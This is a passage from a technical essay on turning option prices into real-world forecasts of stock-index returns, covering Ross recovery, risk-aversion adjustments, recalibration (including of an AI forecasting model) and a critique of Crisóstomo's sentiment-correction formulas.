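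In 2015 Stephen Ross proposed a way to recover probabilities from prices without choosing a utility function or a value of γ. His theorem uses the prices of tickets not only in today's state of the economy but in every state it could be in. Let $A_{ij}$ be the price, in state $i$, of a ticket that pays 1 if the next state is $j$. Ross assumes that

$$A_{ij} = \delta\,\frac{h_j}{h_i}\,P_{ij},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$, $h$ is the value of an extra euro in each state and $\delta$ is a discount factor. Because the probabilities from each state add up to 1,

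$$\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{h_j} = \frac{\delta}{h_i}.$$

If it is possible to get from any state to any other, only one set of positive values for $h$ solves these equations, apart from its scale.

Suppose the economy is either normal or in a slump. In normal times, a ticket for a normal next year costs 0.882 and a ticket for a slump costs 0.147. In a slump, the same tickets cost 0.327 and 0.490. In the solution, $\delta$ is 0.98 and a euro is worth 1.5 times as much in a slump as in normal times. The probability of moving from normal times into a slump is 0.147/(0.98 × 1.5), or 10%.

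Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman replied in 2016 that the theorem can give the wrong probabilities because the kernel may contain another factor, which they call a martingale component. This factor depends on the move from one state to the next and averages 1 under the true probabilities. For example, a slump that permanently lowers people's income may be worse for them than the state of the economy alone would suggest.

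In the example, the true probability of a slump could be 8%, with an extra factor of 1.25 on that move and 0.978 on staying in normal times. The ticket prices would be the same, and Ross's method would still give 10%. Like this extra factor, the sentiment function is positive and averages 1 under the real-world probabilities, so the two have the same mathematical form. If investors overestimate the probability of a slump at 10%, the method recovers their belief, not the true probability. Ross's method can therefore remove one kind of risk aversion, but it can't show whether the result includes an error.

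### Short horizons and disagreement between investors

The puzzle seems to come mostly from short horizons. Driessen, Koëter and Wilms (2025), in *Horizon Effects in the Pricing Kernel*, found U-shaped kernels for S&P 500 options with up to 12 months to expiry, and traced the shape to the first month. When they removed that month's effect, the remaining kernels matched standard models in which investors fear lasting changes in growth.

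Driessen and colleagues' result is easier to explain if part of the one-month kernel comes from short-lived fears or demand for short-dated protection than if investors have unusual lasting preferences, though they don't claim that investors are mistaken. The result also suggests a correction for sentiment may matter more for one-month forecasts, like those for the Spanish index, than for longer ones.

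Other evidence on horizons is inconsistent. *Illuminating the Pricing Kernels* (Li and Ou, 2025) found mostly W-shaped kernels at short maturities, whereas Shiraya and colleagues found that the W shape became clearer at longer maturities. Both studied S&P 500 options. Until such studies agree on the kernel's shape, the shape is weak evidence for any one cause.

Dalderop and Linton (2024), in *Estimating a Density Ratio Model for Stock Market Risk and Option Demand*, attribute the U shape to disagreement about volatility, an explanation that falls between shared error and no error. In their model, investors have different beliefs about returns, and those more willing to take risks have more influence on prices. The true distribution is also a weighted combination of these beliefs, but its weights can differ from those that determine prices.

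Suppose one investor expects a monthly standard deviation of 4% and another expects 6%, and the second is willing to take three times as much risk. If both beliefs are normal distributions with the same mean, the model gives a market standard deviation of 5.2%. If the true distribution weights the two beliefs equally, its standard deviation is 4.7%. The market then seems underconfident because the investor with more influence on prices expects the larger standard deviation.

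Dalderop and Linton tested this with records of who bought and sold S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2017. When customers' net demand for payoffs from large market moves was low, the kernel was U-shaped and fell steeply from the left, which means protection against a crash was expensive. When that demand was high, the left side no longer clearly sloped downwards. Demand pressure alone would suggest the opposite. After the 2008 crisis, customers switched from buying such protection to selling it. They were selling when it was expensive, which may help to explain the result.

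### Two explanations for the same prices

Suppose that in the three-outcome market, with risk-neutral probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, investors' fear is milder than before and the true probability of a fall is 0.15 instead of 0.10. One economist thinks γ is 2 and investors exaggerate the risk of a fall. Another thinks γ is 4.2 and investors make no errors.

| Index ends at | Investors' beliefs if γ is 2 | Truth if γ is 2 and investors are too fearful | Truth if γ is 4.2 and investors make no errors |
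|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.201 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| 110 | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.361 |

The two economists disagree about human behaviour, but their forecasts are nearly the same. Both expect the index to average about 102. If the first is right, the second's expected loss over 254 months is only 0.13 log points. The expected difference would take about 300 years of monthly outcomes to reach 1.92 log points, the usual threshold for a 5% test of one parameter. A forecaster who used a γ of 2 and ignored the fear would lose 2.8 log points over the same 254 months, about 20 times as much.

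A forecaster therefore needs the total correction, and can estimate it without deciding what caused it. Dalderop and Linton estimate it by comparing outcomes with the probabilities implied by option prices. If option prices always implied a 0.25 probability of a fall, but a fall occurred in 15 of 100 months, the correction for a fall would be 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Applied to S&P 500 options, their method usually lowered volatility forecasts, especially when option-implied volatility was high.

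Shiraya and colleagues also estimated the total correction and used it to forecast how much shares would earn above the riskless rate. Their forecast had a lower squared error than one based on the historical average, by 1.8% at 30 days and 22.6% at 360 days. At 30 days, however, it did no better than two simpler estimates calculated directly from option prices.

The cause does matter to a forecaster if fear and risk aversion change at different times. Suppose the fear disappears but the true probabilities stay at 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35. If γ is 2, the risk-neutral probability of a fall drops from 0.25 to 0.19. A forecaster who still uses a γ of 4.2 would then estimate the true probability of a fall at 0.11 instead of 0.15. One who attributes part of the correction to fear but keeps that part unchanged would make almost the same mistake. To do better, either forecaster needs a separate measure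 of mood that shows when the fear has gone.

An economist who wants to explain prices needs to know how much of the correction comes from each cause. If crash insurance is expensive because people dislike losses, its sellers earn a reward for taking on a risk others want to avoid. If people are instead exaggerating the danger, the sellers profit from a mistake, and better information could lower the price.

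Evidence on whether the remainder is sentiment has to come partly from outside option prices and returns. When Kim tested 12 variables one at a time, six helped to explain changes in the kernel. A measure of investor sentiment was among them, but the VIX and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates were the most informative. Surveys give more direct support for the fear explanation. William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Robert Shiller found in 2016 that respondents' crash probabilities were far higher than the historical frequency of crashes. However, the people who answer surveys may not be the ones whose trades set index option prices.

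## From option prices to a risk-adjusted forecast

Forecasters have to build a density from one day's option prices before they can remove risk aversion or sentiment from it. Crisóstomo does this in five ways on each of 254 dates, 28 days before the monthly options on the Spanish index expire. Each date has prices for 26 options on average, with a range of 8 to 72. The prices are the midpoints of the bids and asks quoted at that moment. Crisóstomo does not use the exchange's official closing prices because the exchange calculates them by assuming that implied volatility changes linearly with the strike, and a density built from them would partly reproduce that assumption.

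### Five ways to build the risk-neutral density

The Black–Scholes–Merton model, the simplest, assumes that volatility is constant, so the log return over any period follows a normal distribution and the future price a lognormal one. The only input from the option market is the implied volatility at the current index level, which Crisóstomo interpolates from the two options with the closest strikes. If volatility is 20% a year, the standard deviation over 28 days is 20% × √(28/365), or 5.5%. A change in option prices can widen or narrow this density but can't make it lopsided. In practice, index options with low strikes usually have higher implied volatilities than those with high strikes, which the lognormal density doesn't reflect.

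Steven Heston's 1993 model allows volatility to change at random:

$$\frac{dF}{F} = \sqrt{V}\,dW_1, \qquad dV = a(\bar V - V)\,dt + \eta\sqrt{V}\,dW_2.$$

Here $F$ is the futures price, $V$ is its variance, and $dW_1$ and $dW_2$ are random shocks with correlation $\rho$. The variance drifts back towards its long-run level $\bar V$ at speed $a$, and $\eta$ sets how strongly shocks move the variance. If $\rho$ is negative, volatility tends to rise as the index falls, which gives the density a long left tail. A higher $\eta$ makes both tails fatter.

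In *A multi-horizon comparison of density forecasts for the S&P 500*, Shackleton, Taylor and Yu (2010) fitted this model to option prices on every trading day from 1990 to 2004. The median estimates were −0.66 for $\rho$, 4.15 for $a$ and 0.0452 for $\bar V$, equivalent to a volatility of 21%. With these values, if volatility were 40% today, the expected variance in 28 days would correspond to a volatility of about 36%.

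David Bates added sudden jumps in 1996. The Bates model needs three more numbers: how often jumps happen, their average size and how much their size varies. Shackleton and colleagues' median estimates were 0.47 jumps a year and an average jump of about −6%, which implies about a 3.6% chance of a jump within 28 days. Jumps matter most over short periods, when volatility has little time to rise enough to produce a large loss.

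Adding jumps reduced the median squared pricing error by 31%. But the Bates model has eight parameters, so it needs at least eight option prices. On seven dates, Crisóstomo had to reach eight by adding options at their last traded price. With eight prices and eight parameters, a model can fit errors in the quotes almost as easily as real information.

The Variance Gamma model, which Dilip Madan, Peter Carr and Eric Chang published in 1998, produces lopsided densities and fat tails with only three parameters. It treats the market as if it ran on a clock of random speed. Over a period of length $\tau$, the random part of the log return is

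$$H = \theta\,G + \sigma\,W(G),$$

where $G$ is the time that passes on the market's clock and $W$ is an ordinary random walk. $G$ averages $\tau$ and has a variance of $\nu\tau$. When the clock runs fast, the index tends to move further, and if $\theta$ is negative, it also tends to fall. If $\theta$ is zero, the kurtosis of the return is $3(1+\nu/\tau)$. With $\nu$ at 0.05 years, that is about 5 over 28 days, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

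For the Heston, Bates and Variance Gamma models, Crisóstomo searches on each date for the parameters that minimise

$$\sum_i \frac{|C_i - \hat C_i|}{C_i},$$

where $C_i$ is an option's market price and $\hat C_i$ the model's price. Using relative errors prevents the most expensive options from dominating. An error of 2 on a call that costs 200 adds 0.01 to the sum, while an error of 1 on a call that costs 5 adds 0.20. Shackleton and colleagues instead minimised squared errors in prices, which would give the first error four times the weight of the second.

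Relative errors may work less well for puts. Crisóstomo converts puts into equivalent calls to check the quotes for consistency, and the preprint doesn't specify whether the errors are relative to the put price or the call price. If the index is at 10,000, a put with a strike of 9,000 that costs 5 is equivalent to a call that costs about 1,005. An error of 1 is 20% of the put price but only 0.1% of the call price. If Crisóstomo used call prices, the fit would give little weight to the left tail.

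The fifth density does not assume a model of how the index moves. It applies the Breeden–Litzenberger formula in a form developed at the New York Fed. Malz, in *Simple and reliable way to compute option-based risk-neutral distributions*, designed the method to be easy to follow and to avoid negative probabilities. The forecaster fits a curve through the implied volatilities and converts it into call prices $C(k)$, as Andersen and colleagues do, keeping volatility constant beyond the quoted strikes. The slope of the call prices gives the cumulative probability:

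$$F^{Q}(k) \approx 1 + e^{r\tau}\,\frac{C(k+\Delta/2) - C(k-\Delta/2)}{\Delta}.$$

The preprint lists the two call prices in the opposite order, which would give values above 1. Crisóstomo sets the step $\Delta$ to 1% of the futures price because this avoids negative probabilities in the sample. A wide step also smooths the spikes that can appear in the density where the constant section begins.

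| Density | Parameters fitted each day | Shapes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 | Wider or narrower |
| Variance Gamma | 3 | Lopsided, with fat tails |
| Heston | 5 | Lopsided, with fat tails that depend on how volatility changes |
| Bates | 8 | As Heston, with sudden jumps |
| Breeden–Litzenberger (Malz) | None; a curve through all the quotes | Almost any shape between the quoted strikes, lognormal tails beyond them |

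Crisóstomo uses options with only one expiry date at a time, so their prices can't reliably determine all of Heston's parameters. With $a$ at 4.15, the expected average variance over 28 days is 86% today's variance and 14% the long-run level, so raising one and lowering the other can leave option prices almost unchanged. The density would also stay almost the same, so this would be a problem for someone studying volatility but not for a forecaster, who needs only the density.

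### Removing risk aversion

Under power utility, dividing the risk-neutral density by marginal utility, $x^{-\gamma}$, is the same as multiplying it by $x^{\gamma}$. After rescaling, the risk-adjusted density is

$$f^{RA}(x) = \frac{x^{\gamma} f^{Q}(x)}{\int_0^\infty y^{\gamma} f^{Q}(y)\,dy}.$$

If γ is 2 and $x$ is the final price divided by today's futures price, the density 10% above the futures price is multiplied by 1.21 and the density 10% below it by 0.81. Measuring $x$ in index points instead would change every multiplier by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

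The lognormal case has an exact solution. If the log return $z$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, then

$$e^{\gamma z}\,e^{-(z-m)^2/(2s^2)} \;\propto\; e^{-(z-m-\gamma s^2)^2/(2s^2)}.$$

The result is another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean that is higher by $\gamma s^2$. With a volatility of 20%, $s^2$ over 28 days is 0.04 × 28/365, or 0.00307. A γ of 2 raises the mean log return by about 0.6 percentage points, and a γ of 4 by about 1.2.

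| γ | Mean log return relative to the futures price | Chance of a fall of 10% or more | Chance of a rise of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.46% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 1.07% | 1.8% | 6.3% |

If the density has a long left tail, the adjustment also makes it narrower, since the tail receives less weight. The variance changes by a proportion of approximately

$$\gamma\,s\,S + \frac{\gamma^2 s^2}{2}(K-3),$$

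where $S$ is the skewness and $K$ the kurtosis of the risk-neutral density. The average skewness in the Spanish data was about −1. If the kurtosis is 5 and $s$ is 5.5%, a γ of 2 lowers the variance by about 10% and the standard deviation by about 5%. Correcting for risk aversion can therefore remove some of what looks like underconfidence as well as some of what looks like pessimism.

Crisóstomo uses γ values of 0, 2 and 4 with each of five densities, which gives the 15 combinations in the study. Because the values are chosen in advance, γ does not depend on the outcomes used to judge the forecasts.

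### Estimating γ from forecast errors

In *Option-Implied Risk Aversion Estimates* (2001; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2004), Bliss and Panigirtzoglou chose the γ that made option-implied forecasts best calibrated. They used options expiring between 1983 and 2001 for the S&P 500 and between 1992 and 2001 for the FTSE 100. For each horizon from one to six weeks, they built a risk-neutral density for every monthly expiry by fitting a smooth curve through implied volatilities, much as Malz did. This gave them 168 to 183 densities at each horizon for the S&P 500 and 99 to 108 for the FTSE 100.

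They then applied the power-utility adjustment with a single γ for the whole sample, choosing the γ with the highest p-value on the Berkowitz test. Choosing γ this way makes the test easier to pass, so they corrected the p-values by simulation. They drew 1,000 sets of outcomes from the risk-neutral densities, so that the true γ was zero, and repeated the search on each set. At a one-week horizon, the correction lowered a p-value of 50% to 30.5%.

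The table gives the Berkowitz p-values before and after the adjustment. Failures at the 5% level are in bold.

| Horizon | FTSE 100: risk-neutral | FTSE 100: adjusted | FTSE 100: γ | S&P 500: risk-neutral | S&P 500: adjusted | S&P 500: γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 23.3% | 74.0% | 7.9 | **0.3%** | **3.8%** | 9.5 |
| 2 weeks | **0.6%** | **0.9%** | 4.4 | **0.3%** | **1.0%** | 5.4 |
| 3 weeks | **4.4%** | 20.7% | 5.1 | **0.1%** | 9.6% | 6.9 |
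| 4 weeks | **3.5%** | 11.4% | 4.1 | **2.2%** | 20.4% | 4.1 |
| 5 weeks | **2.1%** | **4.1%** | 3.0 | **0.7%** | 5.1% | 3.5 |
| 6 weeks | **1.8%** | **1.8%** | 2.0 | **0.0%** | **0.3%** | 3.4 |

The risk-neutral densities failed in 11 of 12 cases and the adjusted densities in six. The six-week failures are hard to interpret because consecutive forecast periods overlap, which makes the errors correlated even if the forecasts are good. At four weeks, the horizon closest to Crisóstomo's, the adjusted densities passed for both indices with a γ of about 4.

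The adjustment also changes estimates of extreme losses. At a two-week horizon, the level that the FTSE 100 had a 1% risk-neutral chance of falling below had only a 0.2% to 0.8% chance of being crossed after the adjustment. A bank that used the risk-neutral density would hold too much capital against its shares and too little against bets that shares will fall.

The estimates of γ are imprecise. Bliss and Panigirtzoglou drew 1,000 random samples from their data and re-estimated γ on each. For the S&P 500 at five weeks, the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.4 around 3.5, so 18 years of data aren't enough to tell whether γ is 2 or 4. Still, the spread is much narrower than in the earlier literature they surveyed, where estimates by other methods ran from 0 to 55. At a volatility of 20%, a γ of 55 would mean a risk premium of about 17% a month.

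The estimated γ also reflects any average pessimism. At a volatility of 20%, pessimism of half a percentage point a month would raise the estimate by about 1.6. A forecaster who then corrected separately for average pessimism would remove it twice.

The pattern across horizons also suggests that γ measures more than stable preferences. If annual volatility is 15%, the one-week S&P 500 estimate implies a premium of 21% a year, and the four-week estimate implies 9%. Bliss and Panigirtzoglou suggest that investors with short horizons are more averse to risk because they have less time to recover from a loss. Short-lived fear or demand for short-dated protection would produce the same pattern.

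They also split each sample into halves with high and low implied volatility. At the four-week horizon, estimated γ was 6.9 in the calm half and 2.3 in the volatile half for the S&P 500, and 6.4 and 2.6 for the FTSE 100. Estimates were higher in calm markets at every horizon, which agrees with Schreindorfer and Sichert's later finding that losses hurt investors more when volatility is low.

Exponential utility did slightly better than power utility. Its marginal utility is $e^{-\gamma x}$, so relative risk aversion rises in proportion to the index. It gave a higher p-value in eight of the 12 cases, which would happen about 9% of the time if the two were equally good. However, it implies that risk aversion at four weeks rose from 0.9 to 9.5 as the S&P 500 climbed, and it is hard to see why a higher index should make investors ten times as averse to risk.

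### Estimating γ every month

If γ changes, a forecaster could try to estimate it from each date's option prices. Gurdip Bakshi and Dilip Madan showed in 2006 how to do this by solving the variance formula above for γ. Risk aversion makes the risk-neutral variance larger than the variance investors expect, so a forecaster can estimate γ from the size of the gap. Crisóstomo uses this method as an alternative to fixed values, with the variance of the last 30 trading days as a proxy for the expected variance, and skewness and kurtosis taken from current option prices.

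The method is very sensitive to the variance estimate. The table uses a risk-neutral standard deviation of 5.5%, a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 5, as before.

| Recent variance compared with risk-neutral variance | γ that fits |
|---|---|
| 10% higher | −1.7 |
| Equal | 0 |
| 10% lower | 2.0 |
| 20% lower | 5.0 |
| 30% lower | None |

Even if returns are normal and volatility is constant, a variance estimated from 30 daily returns has a standard error of about 26% of the true variance. Sampling error alone could therefore move γ through the table's full range from one month to the next. Crisóstomo limits γ to between −1 and 6, which rules out absurd values but may leave many estimates at one of the limits.

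*Improved Option-Implied Estimates of Relative Risk Aversion and Market Risk Premium* (O'Sullivan and Post, 2025) estimates γ from several such conditions at once instead of a single equation. The resulting estimates were more accurate in simulations. With S&P 500 options, they produced lower expected returns and better out-of-sample return forecasts.

### Recalibration without a theory of investors

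A forecaster can also skip γ and learn the correction from past errors. This is recalibration. If only 5% of past outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile, the forecaster halves the probability in that part of the next forecast. In general, if $u = F^{Q}(x)$ is the quantile of the risk-neutral forecast at $x$, and $c(u)$ is the density of past PIT values at that quantile, the new forecast is

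$$f^{RC}(x) = f^{Q}(x)\,c(u).$$

Paul Fackler and Robert King, who studied options on agricultural commodities, recommended a beta distribution for $c$ in 1990. Grob and colleagues use the same two-parameter curve for their bets against a forecaster. Shackleton and colleagues applied it to the S&P 500, re-estimating the parameters on each date from earlier outcomes only. Previous studies had estimated such corrections from the whole sample, including outcomes that came after the forecast.

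The one-day risk-neutral densities from Heston's model were too wide. Only 5.7% of outcomes fell below the 10th percentile and 6.6% above the 90th. The beta distribution used to recalibrate them had average parameters of 1.43 and 1.41, which multiply the density by about 1.23 at the median and 0.40 at the 2nd percentile. At horizons of two weeks or more, the first parameter was on average clearly larger than the second, so recalibration also moved probability from losses to gains, as removing a risk premium would.

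Shackleton and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve. They transformed the PIT values as in the Berkowitz test, replaced each point with a small bell curve and added the curves together. Dividing the total by the normal density gives $c$. Crisóstomo compares this version with the sentiment correction. For the one-day Heston densities, the Berkowitz statistic fell from 241 to 3.7 with the beta curve and 1.0 with the flexible one, both below the rejection threshold of 7.8.

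Recalibration corrects for risk aversion, sentiment, hedging demand and flaws in the option model together, without identifying any of them. A recalibration that depends only on quantiles moves a lognormal forecast by a fixed number of standard deviations. If volatility doubles, the premium it removes also doubles, whereas the premium removed under power utility with a constant γ would quadruple. Bliss and Panigirtzoglou estimate a lower γ in volatile markets, which suggests that the smaller increase is more accurate.

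The method assumes that errors repeat. If past errors cancelled out, as they did for Hamill's forecaster, $c$ would be close to 1 everywhere and recalibration would barely change the forecast.

The flexible curve is also unreliable in the tails. With 100 past outcomes, a single one at the 0.1st percentile would more than triple the density there in the next forecast. If the worst outcome was at the 2nd percentile, the density at the 0.1st would fall to less than a tenth of its original value. The estimated chance of a crash would therefore depend mostly on whether one had happened recently enough to be in the data.

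### Recalibrating an AI forecaster

A forecast can need recalibration even if it contains no risk premium. Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, tested Jev, an AI model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text. Each Friday from January 2025, they gave it the week's 50 most widely published headlines and asked whether the Nasdaq-100 would close lower four weeks later. They chose that start date because trial questions showed that Jev already knew about events up to late 2024.

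Jev's average forecast was 0.48, but the index closed lower only 38% of the time. Zając and Dyrek tried two standard ways to recalibrate the forecasts from past outcomes. Platt scaling converts old probabilities into new ones with a logistic curve, and isotonic regression does so with a step function that never decreases. Both made the forecasts worse. The recalibrated forecasts had average squared errors of 0.246 to 0.280, compared with 0.234 to 0.239 for always giving the historical frequency of declines. Each fit used only 26 to 87 past forecasts, and because the four-week periods overlapped, 26 forecasts contained only six or seven independent outcomes.

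Zając and Dyrek got better results with a simpler correction. They shifted the log odds of all the forecasts by the same amount, so that the average matched the frequency of declines since 1990, about 36.5%. This turns a forecast of 0.48 into about 0.365 and one of 0.54 into about 0.42. The average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.10 to 0.015. But the squared error was 0.236, compared with 0.235 from always forecasting the historical frequency, so the corrected forecasts were calibrated but not informative. The original forecasts had stayed between 0.45 and 0.54, so they contained little information to preserve.

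The test period had 88 weeks, or about 22 independent outcomes. With so few, an observed frequency of 38% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.38 could be due to chance. The evidence of a bias is stronger for a second question, in which Zając and Dyrek asked about a fall of more than 10%. Jev's average forecast with headlines was 0.24, although such falls had followed only about 4% of weeks in the index's history.

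The shift also relies on declines staying as frequent as they were in the past, though not on the whole pattern of errors staying the same. Declines in the test period were nearly as common as they had been since 1990. If the index had closed lower in 55% of the weeks, Jev's original average of 0.48 would have been closer to the actual frequency than the corrected 0.365.

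## The correction of mean, spread and tails

Recalibration uses past forecast errors, so it can adjust for a change in investors' mood only after outcomes have revealed it. Crisóstomo instead looks for signs of sentiment in the market on the day of the forecast and does not use the outcomes of earlier forecasts. The method adjusts the risk-adjusted density only in months when implied volatility, trading volume or option-implied skewness is at an extreme.

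### Three adjustments and one function

The method uses one number to correct each type of error. It shifts the mean of the density by θ1, multiplies the spread by θ2, and uses θ3 to set how much probability moves from one tail to the other. When there is no sentiment, θ1 is 0, θ2 is 1 and θ3 is 0.

| Investors' error | Value | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | θ1 above 0 | Raises the mean |
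| Optimism | θ1 below 0 | Lowers the mean |
| Underconfidence | θ2 below 1 | Narrows the spread |
| Overconfidence | θ2 above 1 | Widens the spread |
| Fear of a crash | θ3 above 0 | Moves probability from the left tail to the right |
| Exuberance about large gains | θ3 below 0 | Moves probability from the right tail to the left |

The adjustments for mean and spread move each outcome $x$ to a new place:

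$$\hat x = \theta_1 + \theta_2\,x + (1-\theta_2)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the risk-adjusted density. The last term keeps the mean in place when only the spread changes. Suppose the mean return is 1%, θ1 is 0.1 percentage points and θ2 is 1.1. A return of −20% then moves to 0.1 − 22 − 0.1 = −22%, and takes its probability with it.

Moving every outcome this way gives a new density, $f^{mv}$. Crisóstomo notes that no simple pricing kernel produces such a shift for all the option models in the study, and so calculates the kernel afterwards, as the ratio of the old density to the new one:

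$$m^{mv}(x) = \frac{f^{RA}(x)}{f^{mv}(x)}.$$

The tail adjustment has a kernel of its own. If $q(\alpha)$ and $q(1-\alpha)$ are the quantiles where the tails begin, it is

$$m^{ts}(x) = \begin{cases} e^{\theta_3\,(q(\alpha)-x)} & \text{in the left tail}\\ 1 & \text{between the tails}\\ e^{-\theta_3\,(x-q(1-\alpha))} & \text{in the right tail.}\end{cases}$$

When θ3 is above 0, the kernel gradually rises above 1 in the left tail and drops below 1 in the right tail, starting from the point where each tail begins. The exponential form keeps every probability positive. Crisóstomo does not give a value for α when introducing the formula.

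The sentiment function is the product of the two kernels, and it divides the risk-adjusted density:

$$\Psi(x) = m^{mv}(x)\,m^{ts}(x), \qquad f^{RW}(x)\;\propto\;\frac{f^{RA}(x)}{\Psi(x)}.$$

The tail adjustment is similar to the earlier removal of risk aversion, which multiplies the density by $x^{\gamma}$. For prices near the futures price, $e^{\theta_3 x}$ changes at almost the same rate as $x^{\theta_3}$, so a θ3 of 1 has roughly the same effect on the tails as raising γ by one, and it leaves the middle unchanged.

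### The market signals

The signal for optimism is implied volatility at the current index level minus its average over the previous three months. Pessimistic investors buy more protection, which raises implied volatility. Crisóstomo uses the change in implied volatility instead of its level because Lee Smales found in 2017 that changes explain later returns better.

The signal for overconfidence is trading volume in the Spanish index's shares over the last 20 business days, divided by the average of the previous three months. Earlier studies linked overconfidence to heavier trading. Volume falls every August for reasons unrelated to confidence, so Crisóstomo adjusts for this using past Augusts.

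The signal for the tails is the skewness of the risk-neutral distribution. Crisóstomo calculates it with a method that Gurdip Bakshi, Nikunj Kapadia and Dilip Madan published in 2003. The method uses option prices to value three hypothetical contracts, which pay the square, cube and fourth power of the return, and it requires no model of how the index moves. Heavy demand for puts that pay only in a crash makes the skewness more negative.

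| Signal | Trigger | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in implied volatility | Below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of past changes | Mean moves by up to one month's interest | Up to two months' interest |
| Change in trading volume | Below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of past changes | Spread multiplied by 0.83 to 1.2 | Spread multiplied by 0.67 to 1.5 |
| Option-implied skewness | Below −1.5 or above +1.5 | θ3 changes by 1 for each unit beyond the trigger | θ3 changes by 2 for each unit |

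To find the percentiles, Crisóstomo smooths the past values with small bell curves, as in the flexible version of recalibration. The calculation uses only values from earlier months, so the triggers change as data accumulate. Over the whole sample, the triggers correspond to a rise in implied volatility of more than about 10.6 points or a fall of more than 9.4, and to a rise in volume of more than 51% or a fall of more than 32%.

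The early triggers are rough because the volatility series starts in December 1994 and the first forecast dates from November 1995. The first 95th percentile therefore depended on eight past changes and lay above the largest of them.

### One month worked through

Suppose that implied volatility has jumped to 29% from an average of 17% over the previous three months, a change at the 97.5th percentile of past changes. The interest rate is 3%, trading volume is also at its 97.5th percentile, and the skewness is −2.5. With a γ of 2, the risk-adjusted density of the return over 28 days has a mean about 1.3% above the futures price and a spread of 8%. This example treats the density as normal to keep the arithmetic simple. The three signals seldom occur together. In the Spanish data, at most 14 months had more than one correction.

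Interest over 28 days is 3% × 28/360, or 0.23%. The 97.5th percentile is halfway between the trigger and the maximum, so in the low setting θ1 is half of that interest, or 0.12 percentage points.

If the multiplier θ2 rises in a straight line from 1 at the trigger to 1.2 at the maximum, it is 1.1 at the same halfway position, and the spread becomes 8.8%. The straight line is an assumption, because the printed formula for θ2 can't be right, for reasons explained below.

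The skewness is one unit beyond its trigger, so θ3 is 1. If the tails are the outer 5% on each side of the risk-adjusted density, they begin at returns of −11.9% and +14.5%. At a return of −20%, the tail kernel is $e^{0.081}$, or about 1.08.

| Sentiment function, low setting | Return of −20% | Return of 0% | Return of +20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Spread | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
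| Tails | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| All three | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.63 |

The mean and tail corrections imply that investors overestimate the probability of a 20% fall, by 4% and 8% respectively. The spread correction implies that they underestimate it by 41%, which outweighs the other two. The next table shows the effect on the forecast.

| Forecast | Fall of 10% or more | Fall of 20% or more | Rise of 20% or more |
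|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-adjusted | 7.9% | 0.39% | 0.97% |
| After the mean correction | 7.7% | 0.37% | 1.01% |
| After the spread correction | 9.7% | 0.75% | 1.74% |
| After the tail correction | 9.5% | 0.67% | 1.89% |
| All three, high setting | 11.6% | 1.24% | 3.92% |

Without the signal from trading volume, the other two corrections would lower the chance of a 20% fall only from 0.39% to 0.33%. Trading volume therefore determines whether the method treats investors as too fearful or not fearful enough this month.

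The mean correction is so small that outcomes could hardly ever confirm it. Even if investors were too pessimistic by exactly 0.12 percentage points, correcting the error would improve the expected log score for that month by only 0.0001. With a monthly spread of 8%, a forecaster would need about 18,000 such months to distinguish an average error of that size from chance.

### Interest rates and the size of the mean shift

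Crisóstomo's formula for pessimism, when the change in implied volatility is at a percentile $\alpha$ above 0.95, amounts to

$$\theta_1 = \left(e^{r\tau}-1\right)k_1\,\frac{\alpha-0.95}{0.05},$$

where $k_1$ is 1 in the low setting and 2 in the high one. The formula for optimism is its mirror image. Because the interest rate $r$ sets the size of the correction, the same jump in volatility moves the mean twice as far at 6% as at 3%. At zero it doesn't move the mean at all, and at negative rates it moves the mean the wrong way.

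| Interest rate | Mean shift at the 97.5th percentile, low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | +0.23 points | +0.47 points |
| 3% | +0.12 points | +0.23 points |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| −0.34% | −0.013 points | −0.026 points |

Negative rates occurred during the sample. From 1999 Crisóstomo uses one-month Euribor, the rate at which euro area banks lend to each other for a month. Finadium's *Euribor goes negative* reports the rate's first reading below zero, −0.002%, after an average of 2.23% since 1998. According to the ECB's *Economic Bulletin, Issue 1 / 2018* (2018), the rate averaged −0.07% in 2015 and −0.34% in 2016, the last two years of the Spanish data.

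In those two years, a jump in fear would on average have lowered the forecast mean instead of raising it. The reversed shifts were too small to do much harm, but the correction for optimism and pessimism had in effect stopped working. Using the absolute value of the interest rate would fix the sign, but the shift would still vanish when rates are near zero. Crisóstomo gives no reason why investors' errors should shrink when central banks cut rates. Tying the shift to the spread of the forecast would avoid the problem, since the spread is usually wide when investors are afraid.

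### Errors in the printed formulas

The formulas in Crisóstomo's preprint contradict the surrounding text in several places, and the Spanish regulator's November 2020 working paper repeats these contradictions. This table compares the formulas with the text, using the values from the worked month in the low setting.

| Quantity | Printed formula gives | Text requires |
|---|---|---|
| θ2 in a normal month | 0 | 1 |
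| θ2 with volume at the 97.5th percentile | 0.6 | Between 1 and 1.2 |
| θ3 with a skewness of −2.5 | −1 | +1 |

Because θ2 multiplies the spread, θ2 = 0 would put all the probability on a single return, and the log score would be minus infinity in almost every month. The reported scores are finite, so the calculations must have used θ2 = 1.

The printed formula also fails in months when the signal fires. Above the 95th percentile it is

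$$\theta_2 = k_2\,\frac{\alpha-0.95}{0.05},$$

with $k_2$ equal to 1.2 in the low setting. This starts at 0 and passes 1 only above the 99.2nd percentile, so for most overconfident months it would narrow a forecast that the text says should be wider. The text gives a range of 0.83 to 1.2. A formula that fits it is

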